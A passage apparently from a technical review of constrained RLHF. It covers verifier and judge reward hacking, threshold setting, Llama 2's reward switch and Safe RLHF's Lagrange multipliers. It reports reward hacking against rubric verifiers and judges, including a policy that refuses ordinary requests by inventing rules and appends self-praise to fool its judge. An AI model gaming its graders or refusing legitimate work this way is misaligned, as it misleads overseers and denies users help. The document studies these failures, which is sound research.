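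Developers can also constrain the reward model's own training. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) limit how much a reward model's average predicted probability for the human-preferred answer can differ between demographic groups. With one version of this constraint, a small Gemma model's bias score on ambiguous questions about social groups fell from 14.7 to 6.8.

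Choi and colleagues also prove that the policy's unfairness can't exceed the reference policy's by more than √(2·KL). If unfairness is measured as a gap between two probabilities, it can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing once the KL divergence is above 0.5 nats. A developer who wants to know how the policy treats different groups still has to measure the policy.

### Satisfying the score without the property

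A score for a protected attribute is a proxy, and a policy can learn to raise the score without improving the attribute itself. Suppose an auxiliary model for candour gives the same score to a real criticism of the user's plan and a stock sentence that every plan carries risks. If the criticism lowers the main reward by 0.5 and the stock sentence lowers it by only 0.05, the policy gets a higher total reward for the stock sentence.

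If the candour score enters training with a weight λ, it adds the same amount to both answers' rewards, so only the main reward changes their relative odds. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the stock sentence relative to the real criticism by e^4.5, or about 90. Raising λ makes both kinds of answer more common but doesn't change their odds relative to each other.

A constraint applies this pressure only until the policy reaches the threshold. In the experiments below, the judge's score was the whole reward and training maximised it throughout, so the pressure was stronger than a mild constraint would apply. But a constraint with a demanding threshold that conflicts with the main reward might stay active for the whole run and come closer to these conditions.

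The most detailed measurements concern rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging the answers to a particular prompt. A verifier (a language model in these experiments) decides whether each criterion k holds, giving g_k = 1 or 0, and the reward adds up the results using the criteria's weights w_k:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a response earns credit when that fault is absent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions. The verifier was either weak (GPT-4o-mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

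At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected.

| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with the three models before training | Newly credited criteria that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
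| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, a verifier that agreed with the frontier models on 83% of medical criteria was therefore wrong about most of the new credit it gave. The rise was about the same with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

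In about a third of the 53,447 cases where a verifier wrongly gave credit, the answer met only some of the criterion's requirements. In another third, the verifier credited a claim or explanation that the answer did not contain. In the rest, the verifier accepted too loose a match, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific fact. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

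A strong verifier doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalising faults. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this imbalance as a plausible cause but haven't tested it by changing the weights. They also did only one training run per configuration. A developer writing a candour rubric risks the same imbalance, because "mentions a drawback" is much easier to write and check than "does not bury the main drawback under praise".

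### Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide

Liu and colleagues found that policies exploited a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge at every KL weight they tried. They also varied the judge. Every judge that gave a score without reasoning first, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to reward hacking, and the larger ones only delayed it. Rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, which supplied its training labels, from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but training against the improved judge still ended in reward hacking.

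Training against a judge that reasons before scoring can also raise scores without producing good answers. A policy trained against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters kept scoring higher with gpt-oss-120b as well, even though the 4-billion-parameter judge had lower test agreement (85.9) than the 14-billion-parameter judge. But in the 100 examples that the researchers inspected, the policy consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, by claiming that they broke a platform's rules. It marked the end of its response, added an assessment praising the refusal, and invented a rule forbidding exactly what the user had asked for.

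Another reasoning judge of the same size had almost the same test agreement (85.1) but had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Training against it led to ordinary reward hacking, to which gpt-oss-120b gave low scores. Neither kind of failure was predictable from the small differences in test agreement.

Some flaws in a judge are never exploited, because the policy must first produce answers that trigger them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracked 462 patterns of judge error across 36 training runs. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of outputs that fitted it and were wrong but accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened 14 times. The researchers also built a judge that accepted every answer lacking the required box around the final result. A policy not seeded with such answers produced only 5 of them in 76,800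 samples and never exploited the flaw.

A developer can therefore find some of a score's weak points by sampling from the reference policy and checking which bad answers already get credit. But answers that are rare at the start may become common later. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared its predictions with the rises over the first 300 steps, while Liu and colleagues' policies began their fastest gains under reasoning judges only after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Testbeds with known flaws can help with such comparisons. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces one in which researchers plant chosen biases in a verifier and observe the effect on training.

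### Held-out judges and ensembles

One check is to score the policy with a second judge that is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, grading the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts as met.

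This check works if the two judges make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' frontier models caught many errors that GPT-4o-mini missed, although the researchers caution that all their judges may share some failings. The invented refusals of Liu and colleagues' policy are a clear example of a shared failing. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave the policy 89.6%, above the 85.2% of the much stronger Gemini 2.5. The trick worked even though the benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and pairwise comparison. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it either. A held-out judge can reveal a problem, but a high score from it doesn't replace reading a sample of the outputs.

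Ensembles use several judges during training, so an answer has to satisfy more than one. If three judges each wrongly accepted 30% of empty caveats, all three would accept 2.7% if their errors were independent and 30% if their errors were identical. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. According to the literature reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reward models built from separately pretrained networks hold up better than models that differ only in their fine-tuning, but some failures appear in every member. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles often need more compute for training or scoring.

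Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that doesn't need a second judge. They generate answers from the policy with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much the answers' probability under the same policy drops when the rubric is removed. This gap usually narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak verifier, it stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores, while the weak verifier's score was still rising. The method can suggest when to stop training, but it cannot identify which criteria the policy is exploiting or detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

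### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the auxiliary model, as Dai and colleagues did in each round. Raters can then mark down tricks that the old model rewarded. Relabelling is expensive, and as Chen, Zhu and colleagues note, it relies on raters who don't share the bias. New comparisons from people who prefer long answers will produce another reward model that favours length. Wang and colleagues suggest, as part of a hypothesis, that repeated rounds can even leave the policy and the evaluator with the same blind spots.

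*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using disagreement among ensemble members to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

Fresh data can also make a sound verifier look broken. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems where success required both a correct answer and a box around it. One verifier scored only the box. They tested it by its AUC, which here is the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

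Training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65%, and the box verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The verifier could still recognise unboxed answers almost perfectly. Before training, 16% of the failures had a box, and afterwards 96% did, so nearly all the remaining failures were errors in the mathematics that a box verifier can't detect. If q is the share of failures that already have a box, even a perfect box verifier has an AUC of

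$$\mathrm{AUC}=1-\frac{q}{2}$$

because it separates successes from unboxed failures every time and can only guess about the rest. That gives 0.92 before training and 0.52 after.

Retraining on the policy's latest answers in response to the falling score may make the verifier worse. If the new labels record only overall success, the verifier learns to predict mathematical errors instead of missing boxes. Labels for the box avoid that problem, but the latest answers contain hardly any missing boxes to learn from. In a separate test on text labelled for emotion, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a verifier with correct labels but only eight examples of the target failure, and its AUC was 0.545. They recommend testing a verifier on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping such failures in the data used to retrain it.

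A cost model for harmfulness also runs short of failures to learn from as the policy becomes safer. Dai and colleagues had annotators label safety directly, so their cost model did not have to infer it from a verdict on the whole answer. From the second round, they also added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers tried to provoke harmful answers. This gave the annotators failures to label that the policy would rarely have produced on the original prompts.

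## Choosing a threshold for each attribute

Once an auxiliary model can score an attribute, the developer has to decide what score to require. A threshold has no effect if it is too loose and can limit gains in the main reward if it is too strict. Developers have set thresholds at fixed scores, at the reference policy's level, and at the point where a reward stops tracking quality. For Llama 2, Meta used a switch that changed which reward applied.

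### Fixed limits

An absolute limit is a number on the attribute's own scale. Safe RLHF requires the average cost of the policy's responses to stay below such a number. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same limit but adjusts token selection and keeps the model's weights frozen. A developer can set a limit on length in tokens directly, but has to find out what a learned score's values mean before setting a limit on it.

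*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes one way to choose a threshold. The researchers scored responses from Zephyr-7B-β, a small open chat model, for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0 and sorted them into six bins. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12.

That figure describes individual responses, while the constraint applies to an average. Two responses scoring −2 and −22 average −12, although the second is far below the threshold. The figure also describes Zephyr's responses, and a trained policy may reach the same scores with different responses.

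Some developers try several limits and choose one based on the results. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) compares several limits on harmfulness, using Safe RLHF's reward and cost models to evaluate the policies. Looser limits gave more helpful but less harmless policies, and the researchers chose 1.495 as a good trade-off. On the scale of Safe RLHF's cost model, a response with a cost of 1.495 has an 82% chance of an unsafe label. If the limit is on that scale, it works more like a tuned weight than a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

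### No worse than the reference policy

A developer who mainly wants to prevent deterioration can use the reference policy's average as the threshold, with a small tolerance δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[a_j(x,y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[a_j(x,y)\big]-\delta_j$$

This solves the problem that a score fitted only to comparisons has no natural zero, because any constant added to the score appears on both sides and cancels. It also guarantees that the thresholds are compatible, since the reference policy meets all of them.

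The tolerance has to allow for measurement noise. If 20% of answers have an attribute, a sample of 400 answers estimates that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. But tolerances add up if the developer trains in rounds and uses each round's policy as the next reference. If the rate drops one point per round, it falls five points over five rounds, even though each round stays within the tolerance. Setting every round's threshold relative to the original model avoids this.

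The reference policy's faults also become the standard. If it flatters users in 20% of answers, the constraint allows flattery to stay at 20%.

A developer can also express the limit as a win rate against the starting model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* requires a 50% "win-tie" rate in GPT-4's comparisons. Because this rate counts ties as successes, a model can meet the requirement while losing more often than it wins. If 20% of comparisons are ties, for example, it can reach 50% by winning 30% and losing the other 50%.

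### Llama 2's switch

When Meta trained Llama 2, an open chat model released in 2023, it fitted separate reward models for helpfulness (R_h) and safety (R_s). *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule for combining them:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as safety-related, or } R_s<0.15\\[2pt] R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta converted R_c to a logit, rescaled it, and subtracted a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. For prompts tagged as likely to draw out unsafe responses, Meta used the safety model's score even when it was not below 0.15.

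The switch applies to each response, whereas the constraints above apply to averages. It uses only one of the two scores at a time, so greater helpfulness does not raise the reward on a tagged prompt, and greater safety does not raise it on an untagged prompt once the safety score has passed 0.15.

The reward can therefore jump at the threshold. Suppose the safety score of a response to an untagged prompt rises from 0.14 to 0.16. Before rescaling, its reward changes from −1.8, the logit of 0.14, to the logit of its helpfulness score. The reward rises to 2.2 if the helpfulness score is 0.9 but falls to −2.2 if it is 0.1, so an unhelpful response loses reward by becoming safer. A constraint avoids this because, while it is active, both scores count toward the reward of every response.

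### Finding proxy points

Gao and colleagues showed that true quality can peak and then fall while the measured reward keeps rising. The proxy point is the measured reward at that peak. Setting the threshold there limits the measured reward itself, so the developer does not have to identify which attribute would get worse, but does need some measure of true quality to find the peak.

One alternative is to stop training when quality peaks, and Wang and colleagues describe indicators of when to stop. But if the main reward combines several scores that peak at different times, no single stopping point matches every peak. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each score its own threshold.

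They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of conversations between people in the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the generated line matches the wording of the real one, allowing for synonyms. The other was an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent, such as asking a question, in both lines, and 0 otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues normalised and averaged six automatic metrics into an evaluation score, which they used as a proxy for true quality. Three of the metrics measured overlap with the real line, and three mostly measured the variety of the generated text. They chose metrics that would fall when either reward rose too high, and did not try to model human preferences.

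To find the proxy points, they trained GPT-2 on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, in five runs per reward. The evaluation score rose and then fell for both rewards. They then fitted a surface to the measurements from all ten runs to predict the evaluation score from the two rewards together, ignoring regions with little data. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, a combination that the runs may not have reached.

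The joint peak differed from the two separate ones, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to correlation between the rewards. A small example shows how correlation can have this effect. Suppose two rewards, u and v, determine quality according to

$$Q=u+v-\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac12v^2$$

Suppose quality Q depends on two rewards, u and v, and is highest when both equal 1. If a developer trains on u alone and v rises half as fast, then Q = 1.5u − 0.625u², which peaks at u = 1.2. The peak is above 1 because v is only 0.6 at that point, and raising it still improves quality. If v instead falls half as fast as u rises, quality peaks at u = 0.4. A threshold for u taken from either run would be wrong for a policy trained on both rewards.

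### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

A proxy point can be a minimum, a maximum or an exact target. Moskovitz and colleagues tried all three.

| Version | Training objective | Requirement for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (μ-PPO) | Stay close to the reference policy | At least its proxy point |
| Ceiling (All-PPO) | Maximise the weighted rewards, with a limit on KL | At most its proxy point |
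| Equality (ξ-PPO) | Stay close to the reference policy | Equal to its proxy point |

The floor and equality versions reverse the usual roles by making low KL divergence the main objective and turning the rewards into constraints. These constraints keep the policy from staying where it started.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared these with PPO using fixed weights. They chose the weights using ten tuning runs, to match the ten runs used to find the proxy points. They also tested PPO-SAT, which uses fixed weights to penalise the squared distance from each target. Over five runs per method, the floor and equality versions had the highest evaluation scores, with equality slightly ahead at the end. The floor version let the intent score drift above its proxy point, which may explain the gap.

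The ceiling version kept both rewards below their limits but scored worse. Its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down, and the weights on the constraints swung back and forth during training.

Lowering both targets of the equality version by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them by 10% pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and also made the final score worse. Targets taken from the joint surface also did better than those from the separate peaks.

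Moving the targets by 10% is a large change relative to the range of each metric. In the plots of the single-reward runs, METEOR spans roughly 0.18 to 0.23 and intent roughly 0.44 to 0.50, so a 10% change covers about half of the METEOR range and four-fifths of the intent range. The test supports putting the targets near the proxy points, but it does not show how much a small error would matter.

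When Moskovitz and colleagues tripled the training length from 128,000 steps, with three runs per method, the equality version was also more stable than fixed-weight PPO. Its weights keep adjusting during training, whereas fixed weights suit the training length for which a developer tuned them. However, one equality run became unstable after about twice the normal length, and both its METEOR score and its evaluation score fell.

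### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Ten runs to choose two thresholds would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried searching for the thresholds during training with Nelder-Mead, a method that uses only the evaluation score at each point tested.

With two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. The equality version trains the policy towards a pair and then measures the evaluation score. The search replaces the worst pair with one on the other side of the triangle, then moves further in that direction if the new pair scores well and pulls back if it scores badly.

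The search achieved strong evaluation scores in 256,000 steps, while a method that needs ten preliminary runs and a final one uses about 1.4 million. With BLEU, another word-overlap metric, added as a third reward, the search still beat fixed-weight PPO using one-third of the training steps. This test is less independent because BLEU was also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score.

Random starting thresholds often produced pairs that the policy couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers instead started the search near the untrained model's scores and gave each pair at most an eighth of the total steps. Some searches stopped at a local peak. The range of reachable pairs was small, so a search had a fair chance of starting with a good one.

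### Whether proxy points carry over

The study used one small model and one task, with two rewards in the main experiments, and no people rated the answers. Human ratings matter because the evaluation score can be slightly higher for a line that doesn't fit the conversation than for one that does. In one sample, a doctor has just told a patient with a sore throat that an examination is needed. The floor version's next line, which asks what is wrong with the patient's food, scores 0.67, while a line in which the patient complains of not feeling good scores 0.66.

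Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using learned reward models and Alpaca-7B as the policy. They used an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained three smaller models, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on its labels. They ran PPO several times to locate the proxy point and used the most cautious value. Training held the smaller model's reward near that value, but the gold score kept changing.

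A threshold fixes only the average score, which many different policies can share. Dai, Chen and colleagues suggest a likely reason why the gold score changes. As training went on, more responses contained tokens that were improbable under the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between ordinary responses, but on only 58.10% when the responses contained such tokens. The same reward-model score can therefore mean lower quality later in training. The researchers were testing their own competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

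### Slack and infeasible thresholds

A threshold is slack if the policy would meet it anyway. Its multiplier, the weight that training gives to the constraint, is then zero. Consider again the example in which flattery adds 0.5 to the reward, 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and β is 0.1. Without a limit, the rate rises to 97%. To hold it at a lower rate b, the multiplier λ has to satisfy

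$$0.25\,e^{(0.5-\lambda)/0.1}=\frac{b}{1-b}$$

| Limit on flattery | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0 (slack) |
| 90% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.50 |

The multiplier also measures how much the penalised objective would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. With the limit at 25%, allowing one more percentage point of flattery would raise the objective by about 0.005. A slack threshold doesn't lower the objective, and it still offers protection if the policy later drifts towards it.

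Thresholds are infeasible if no policy can meet them all. Suppose that for 20% of prompts, every answer the model can give is either harmful or a refusal. A developer could then limit refusals to 10% or harmful answers to 5%, but not both, because together those limits cover only 15% of prompts.

With infeasible thresholds, the multipliers keep rising and the main reward counts for less and less. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier at a maximum, ξ_max, in a test on a 70-million-parameter model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead applies a fixed weight to the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, and no penalty below it. For a given policy, the two penalties have the same form. If v is the average cost minus the limit, then

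$$\max_{0\le\xi\le\xi_{\max}}\xi v=\xi_{\max}\max(v,0)$$

When the limit cannot be met, either method behaves like a fixed-weight sum. The main reward still has some influence, but the policy breaks the limit, so the developer has to check the final average.

### Setting several thresholds at once

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructional conversations while requiring minimum average scores. Their main objective was to predict the example responses, with no preference reward or KL penalty. They enforced the thresholds with a logarithmic barrier, a cost that rises steeply as an average approaches its limit. With k constraints, the barrier gives constraint i the weight

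$$\hat\lambda_i=\frac{\mu}{k\,\max(m_i,\mu^2)}$$

where m_i is the margin by which the policy meets the threshold, negative if it fails, and μ shrinks during training. With two constraints and μ = 0.01, a threshold met by a margin of 1 has a weight of 0.005, while a violated one has a weight of 50.

Length needed two thresholds, a minimum and a maximum. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 121.6 tokens.

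| Required average length | Result | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 100–150 | 120.7 | 0.804 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–87.5 | 82.9 | 0.811 |
| 112.5–125 | 117.3 | 0.810 |

The 100–150 range was slack and changed almost nothing. The narrower ranges also held, with little loss on the main task.

Dhillon and colleagues then set minimum scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models whose scores were negatively correlated. They tried seven pairs of minimums, from 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness to 0 and 4, and their models met every pair. Models trained with learned multipliers also met the minimums but overshot them, and had losses of at least 0.822, compared with 0.804 to 0.820 for models trained with the barrier. These differences are small, and the same reward models were used to set the constraints and to check them, so the results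 are little evidence of whether people would find the answers more harmless.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies thresholds while the model generates text. Its method, SITAlign, is based on satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people often accept an option that is good enough. For each new token, SITAlign considers ten candidates, estimates the rewards the finished response would receive, and favours candidates that raise the main reward while keeping the other scores above their thresholds. Because the model's weights stay fixed, a developer can change a threshold without retraining.

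SITAlign's formulation allows any number of thresholds, but each of the three experiments used only one, on harmlessness, humour or faithfulness. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat MOD, a decoding method that combines rewards with weights, by 22.3% in win-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. MOD did better on the attributes with thresholds, so part of SITAlign's advantage came from accepting lower scores on them. A lower weight on harmlessness might have made MOD more helpful too.

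Raising SITAlign's threshold improved the protected attribute slightly before the gains levelled off, while the main reward's win-tie rate fell. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* treats that plateau as evidence that meeting a threshold is enough. But GPT-4 helped to set the harmlessness threshold and also judged the results, so any harm it failed to detect would be missing from both the threshold and the evaluation.

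## Enforcing thresholds with Lagrange multipliers during RL

In the flattery example, a formula gives the multiplier that holds each limit. A developer training a real model has no such formula, because nobody knows before training how the policy will respond to a given multiplier. Developers usually adjust the multiplier while the policy trains.

### From a constraint to an adjustable weight

Take the constrained problem with a single cost c(x, y), for instance 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and a limit d on its average. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective, with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

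$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

We can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize this expression. If the policy exceeds the limit, the last bracket is positive and the opponent can lower the total without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

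Training works in the opposite order, searching first for the best policy at a given λ and then for the λ that minimizes the resulting value. Both orders give the same answer if the policy can be any distribution and at least one policy is strictly within the limit (Slater's condition).

For a fixed λ, the best policy is the exponential tilt from before, with r − λc in place of r. Call it π_λ, and let Z_λ(x) be its normalising constant. The value of the Lagrangian at this policy, and its slope, are

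$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big]+\lambda d,\qquad \frac{dD}{d\lambda}=d-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$$

D is convex, so small steps down its slope lead to the minimum. Each step changes λ by the amount of the violation, multiplied by a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d)\big)$$

The cut-off at zero matters because a negative λ would pay the policy for incurring the cost. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and its own update. In full, the algorithm repeats five steps:

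1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and so does the cost model.
3. For each score, training estimates an advantage, meaning how far the response beat expectations, and combines the two as A_r − λA_c.
4. PPO, or another reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy on the combined advantage.
5. Training compares the average cost with the limit and updates λ.

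Suppose again that 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user and that flattery adds 0.5 to the reward. Suppose also that β is 0.5, the limit is 20%, η is 1, and we train to the best policy for each λ before changing λ.

| Updates to λ | λ | Rate of flattery | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 27% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 24% | 0.04 |
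| 4 | 0.42 | 23% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 20% | 0.002 |

The multiplier approaches 0.5, where it exactly cancels what flattery adds to the reward. Its updates get smaller because the violation shrinks, and each later update closes about a third of the remaining distance to 0.5.

### Safe RLHF's version of the algorithm

Dai and colleagues follow these steps in Safe RLHF, but they update the logarithm of λ:

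$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-d)$$

Here α is a step size and C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The average smooths out chance variation between batches. For example, when the true rate is 20%, an estimate from a batch of 64 responses has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The logarithm keeps λ positive without a cut-off, but a very small λ recovers slowly because each update is scaled by λ itself. If the average cost stays one unit above the limit and α is 0.04, the plain rule would raise λ from 0.01 to 1 in about 25 updates, while the logarithmic rule would need about 2,500.

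Dai and colleagues also divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy's updates larger. They assign half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After the division, the score that training maximises for each response is

$$\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

This differs slightly from the Lagrangian above. Multiplying through by 1 + λ gives a KL coefficient, relative to the main reward, of β(1 + λ)/2, which rises from β/2 to 2β as λ goes from 0 to 3. A violated constraint raises λ, so it also strengthens the pull towards the reference policy.

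### What three rounds did to Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Both people and GPT-4 also rated the final model's answers more helpful. The table gives its gains in Elo, a rating fitted to pairwise comparisons, and the win rate against Alpaca-7B that each gain implies on the usual Elo scale.

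| Quality | Judge | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | +364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | People | +238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268 | 82% |

Refusing everything would have made the model less helpful, so that isn't how it became safer. But these gains are weaker evidence about everyday requests, because many of the evaluation prompts were about safety.

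The fall from 53% to 2% is the effect of the whole procedure, including several changes between rounds besides the constraint.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New red-team prompts | None | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca's training examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Dai and colleagues also retrained the reward and cost models each round, and used the previous round's policy as the new reference. The change in the limit was itself large, since a response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being labeled unsafe, compared with 50% at a cost of 0. Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts were already split almost evenly around a cost of 0, so the first limit may have required only a modest change.

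The red-team prompts were attacks that had worked on the latest model. Some asked it to play a role, and others asked for the advantages of something harmful or told it to include particular text. When asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model listed several, but the third-round model refused. Dai and colleagues credit these prompts with making the later models less harmful. They also put a tenth of the red-team prompts in the evaluation set, so the final model was tested partly on the kinds of prompts it had trained on.

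No run repeated the later rounds without the new prompts, or with the new prompts and a fixed weight in place of λ, so we can't tell how much of the 50-point fall came from the constraint and how much from the data.

### The comparison with fixed weights

Runs that kept the two scores but replaced λ with a constant give better evidence about the constraint. Dai and colleagues trained on r − νc with seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF's policy still improved more.

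That result needs explaining, because in theory a fixed weight equal to the final λ should lead to the same policy. The best constant may have been between the values tested. Alternatively, when training is short and the policy is far from its optimum, a multiplier that starts high and falls once the limit is met may work better than any constant. The KL penalty may also have differed. If the fixed-weight runs used an ordinary KL penalty, raising ν made the scores larger relative to it. Safe RLHF prevents this by dividing by 1 + λ.

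A second comparison used the responses from the first round, before any red-teaming. Annotators gave each pair one overall preference, and Dai and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary PPO on the resulting reward. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Red-teaming prompts can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

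Together these comparisons favour an adjustable multiplier over the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried. The adjustable multiplier still needs tuning, because a developer has to choose the limit, the starting λ and its step size.

### Why λ can oscillate

The flattery rate settled smoothly because β was large. Close to the solution, each update multiplies λ's distance from its final value by

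$$1-\frac{\eta\,p(1-p)}{\beta}$$

where p is the limit on the rate. At β = 0.5 this factor is 0.68. At β = 0.1 it is −0.6, so λ overshoots on alternate sides but still settles. At β = 0.05 it is −2.2, and the rate keeps swinging between almost zero and about 50%. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy react more sharply to each change in λ, so the same step size becomes too large.

Even then, the rate meets the limit on average over a long run. Each update adds η times the excess to λ, so after T updates starting from λ = 0, the average excess is at most λ_T/(ηT). This bound shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded. A run that swings between no flattery and 50% can therefore satisfy a 20% limit on average. But a developer deploys the last policy, and averaging the parameters of many policies does not produce a network with their average behaviour.

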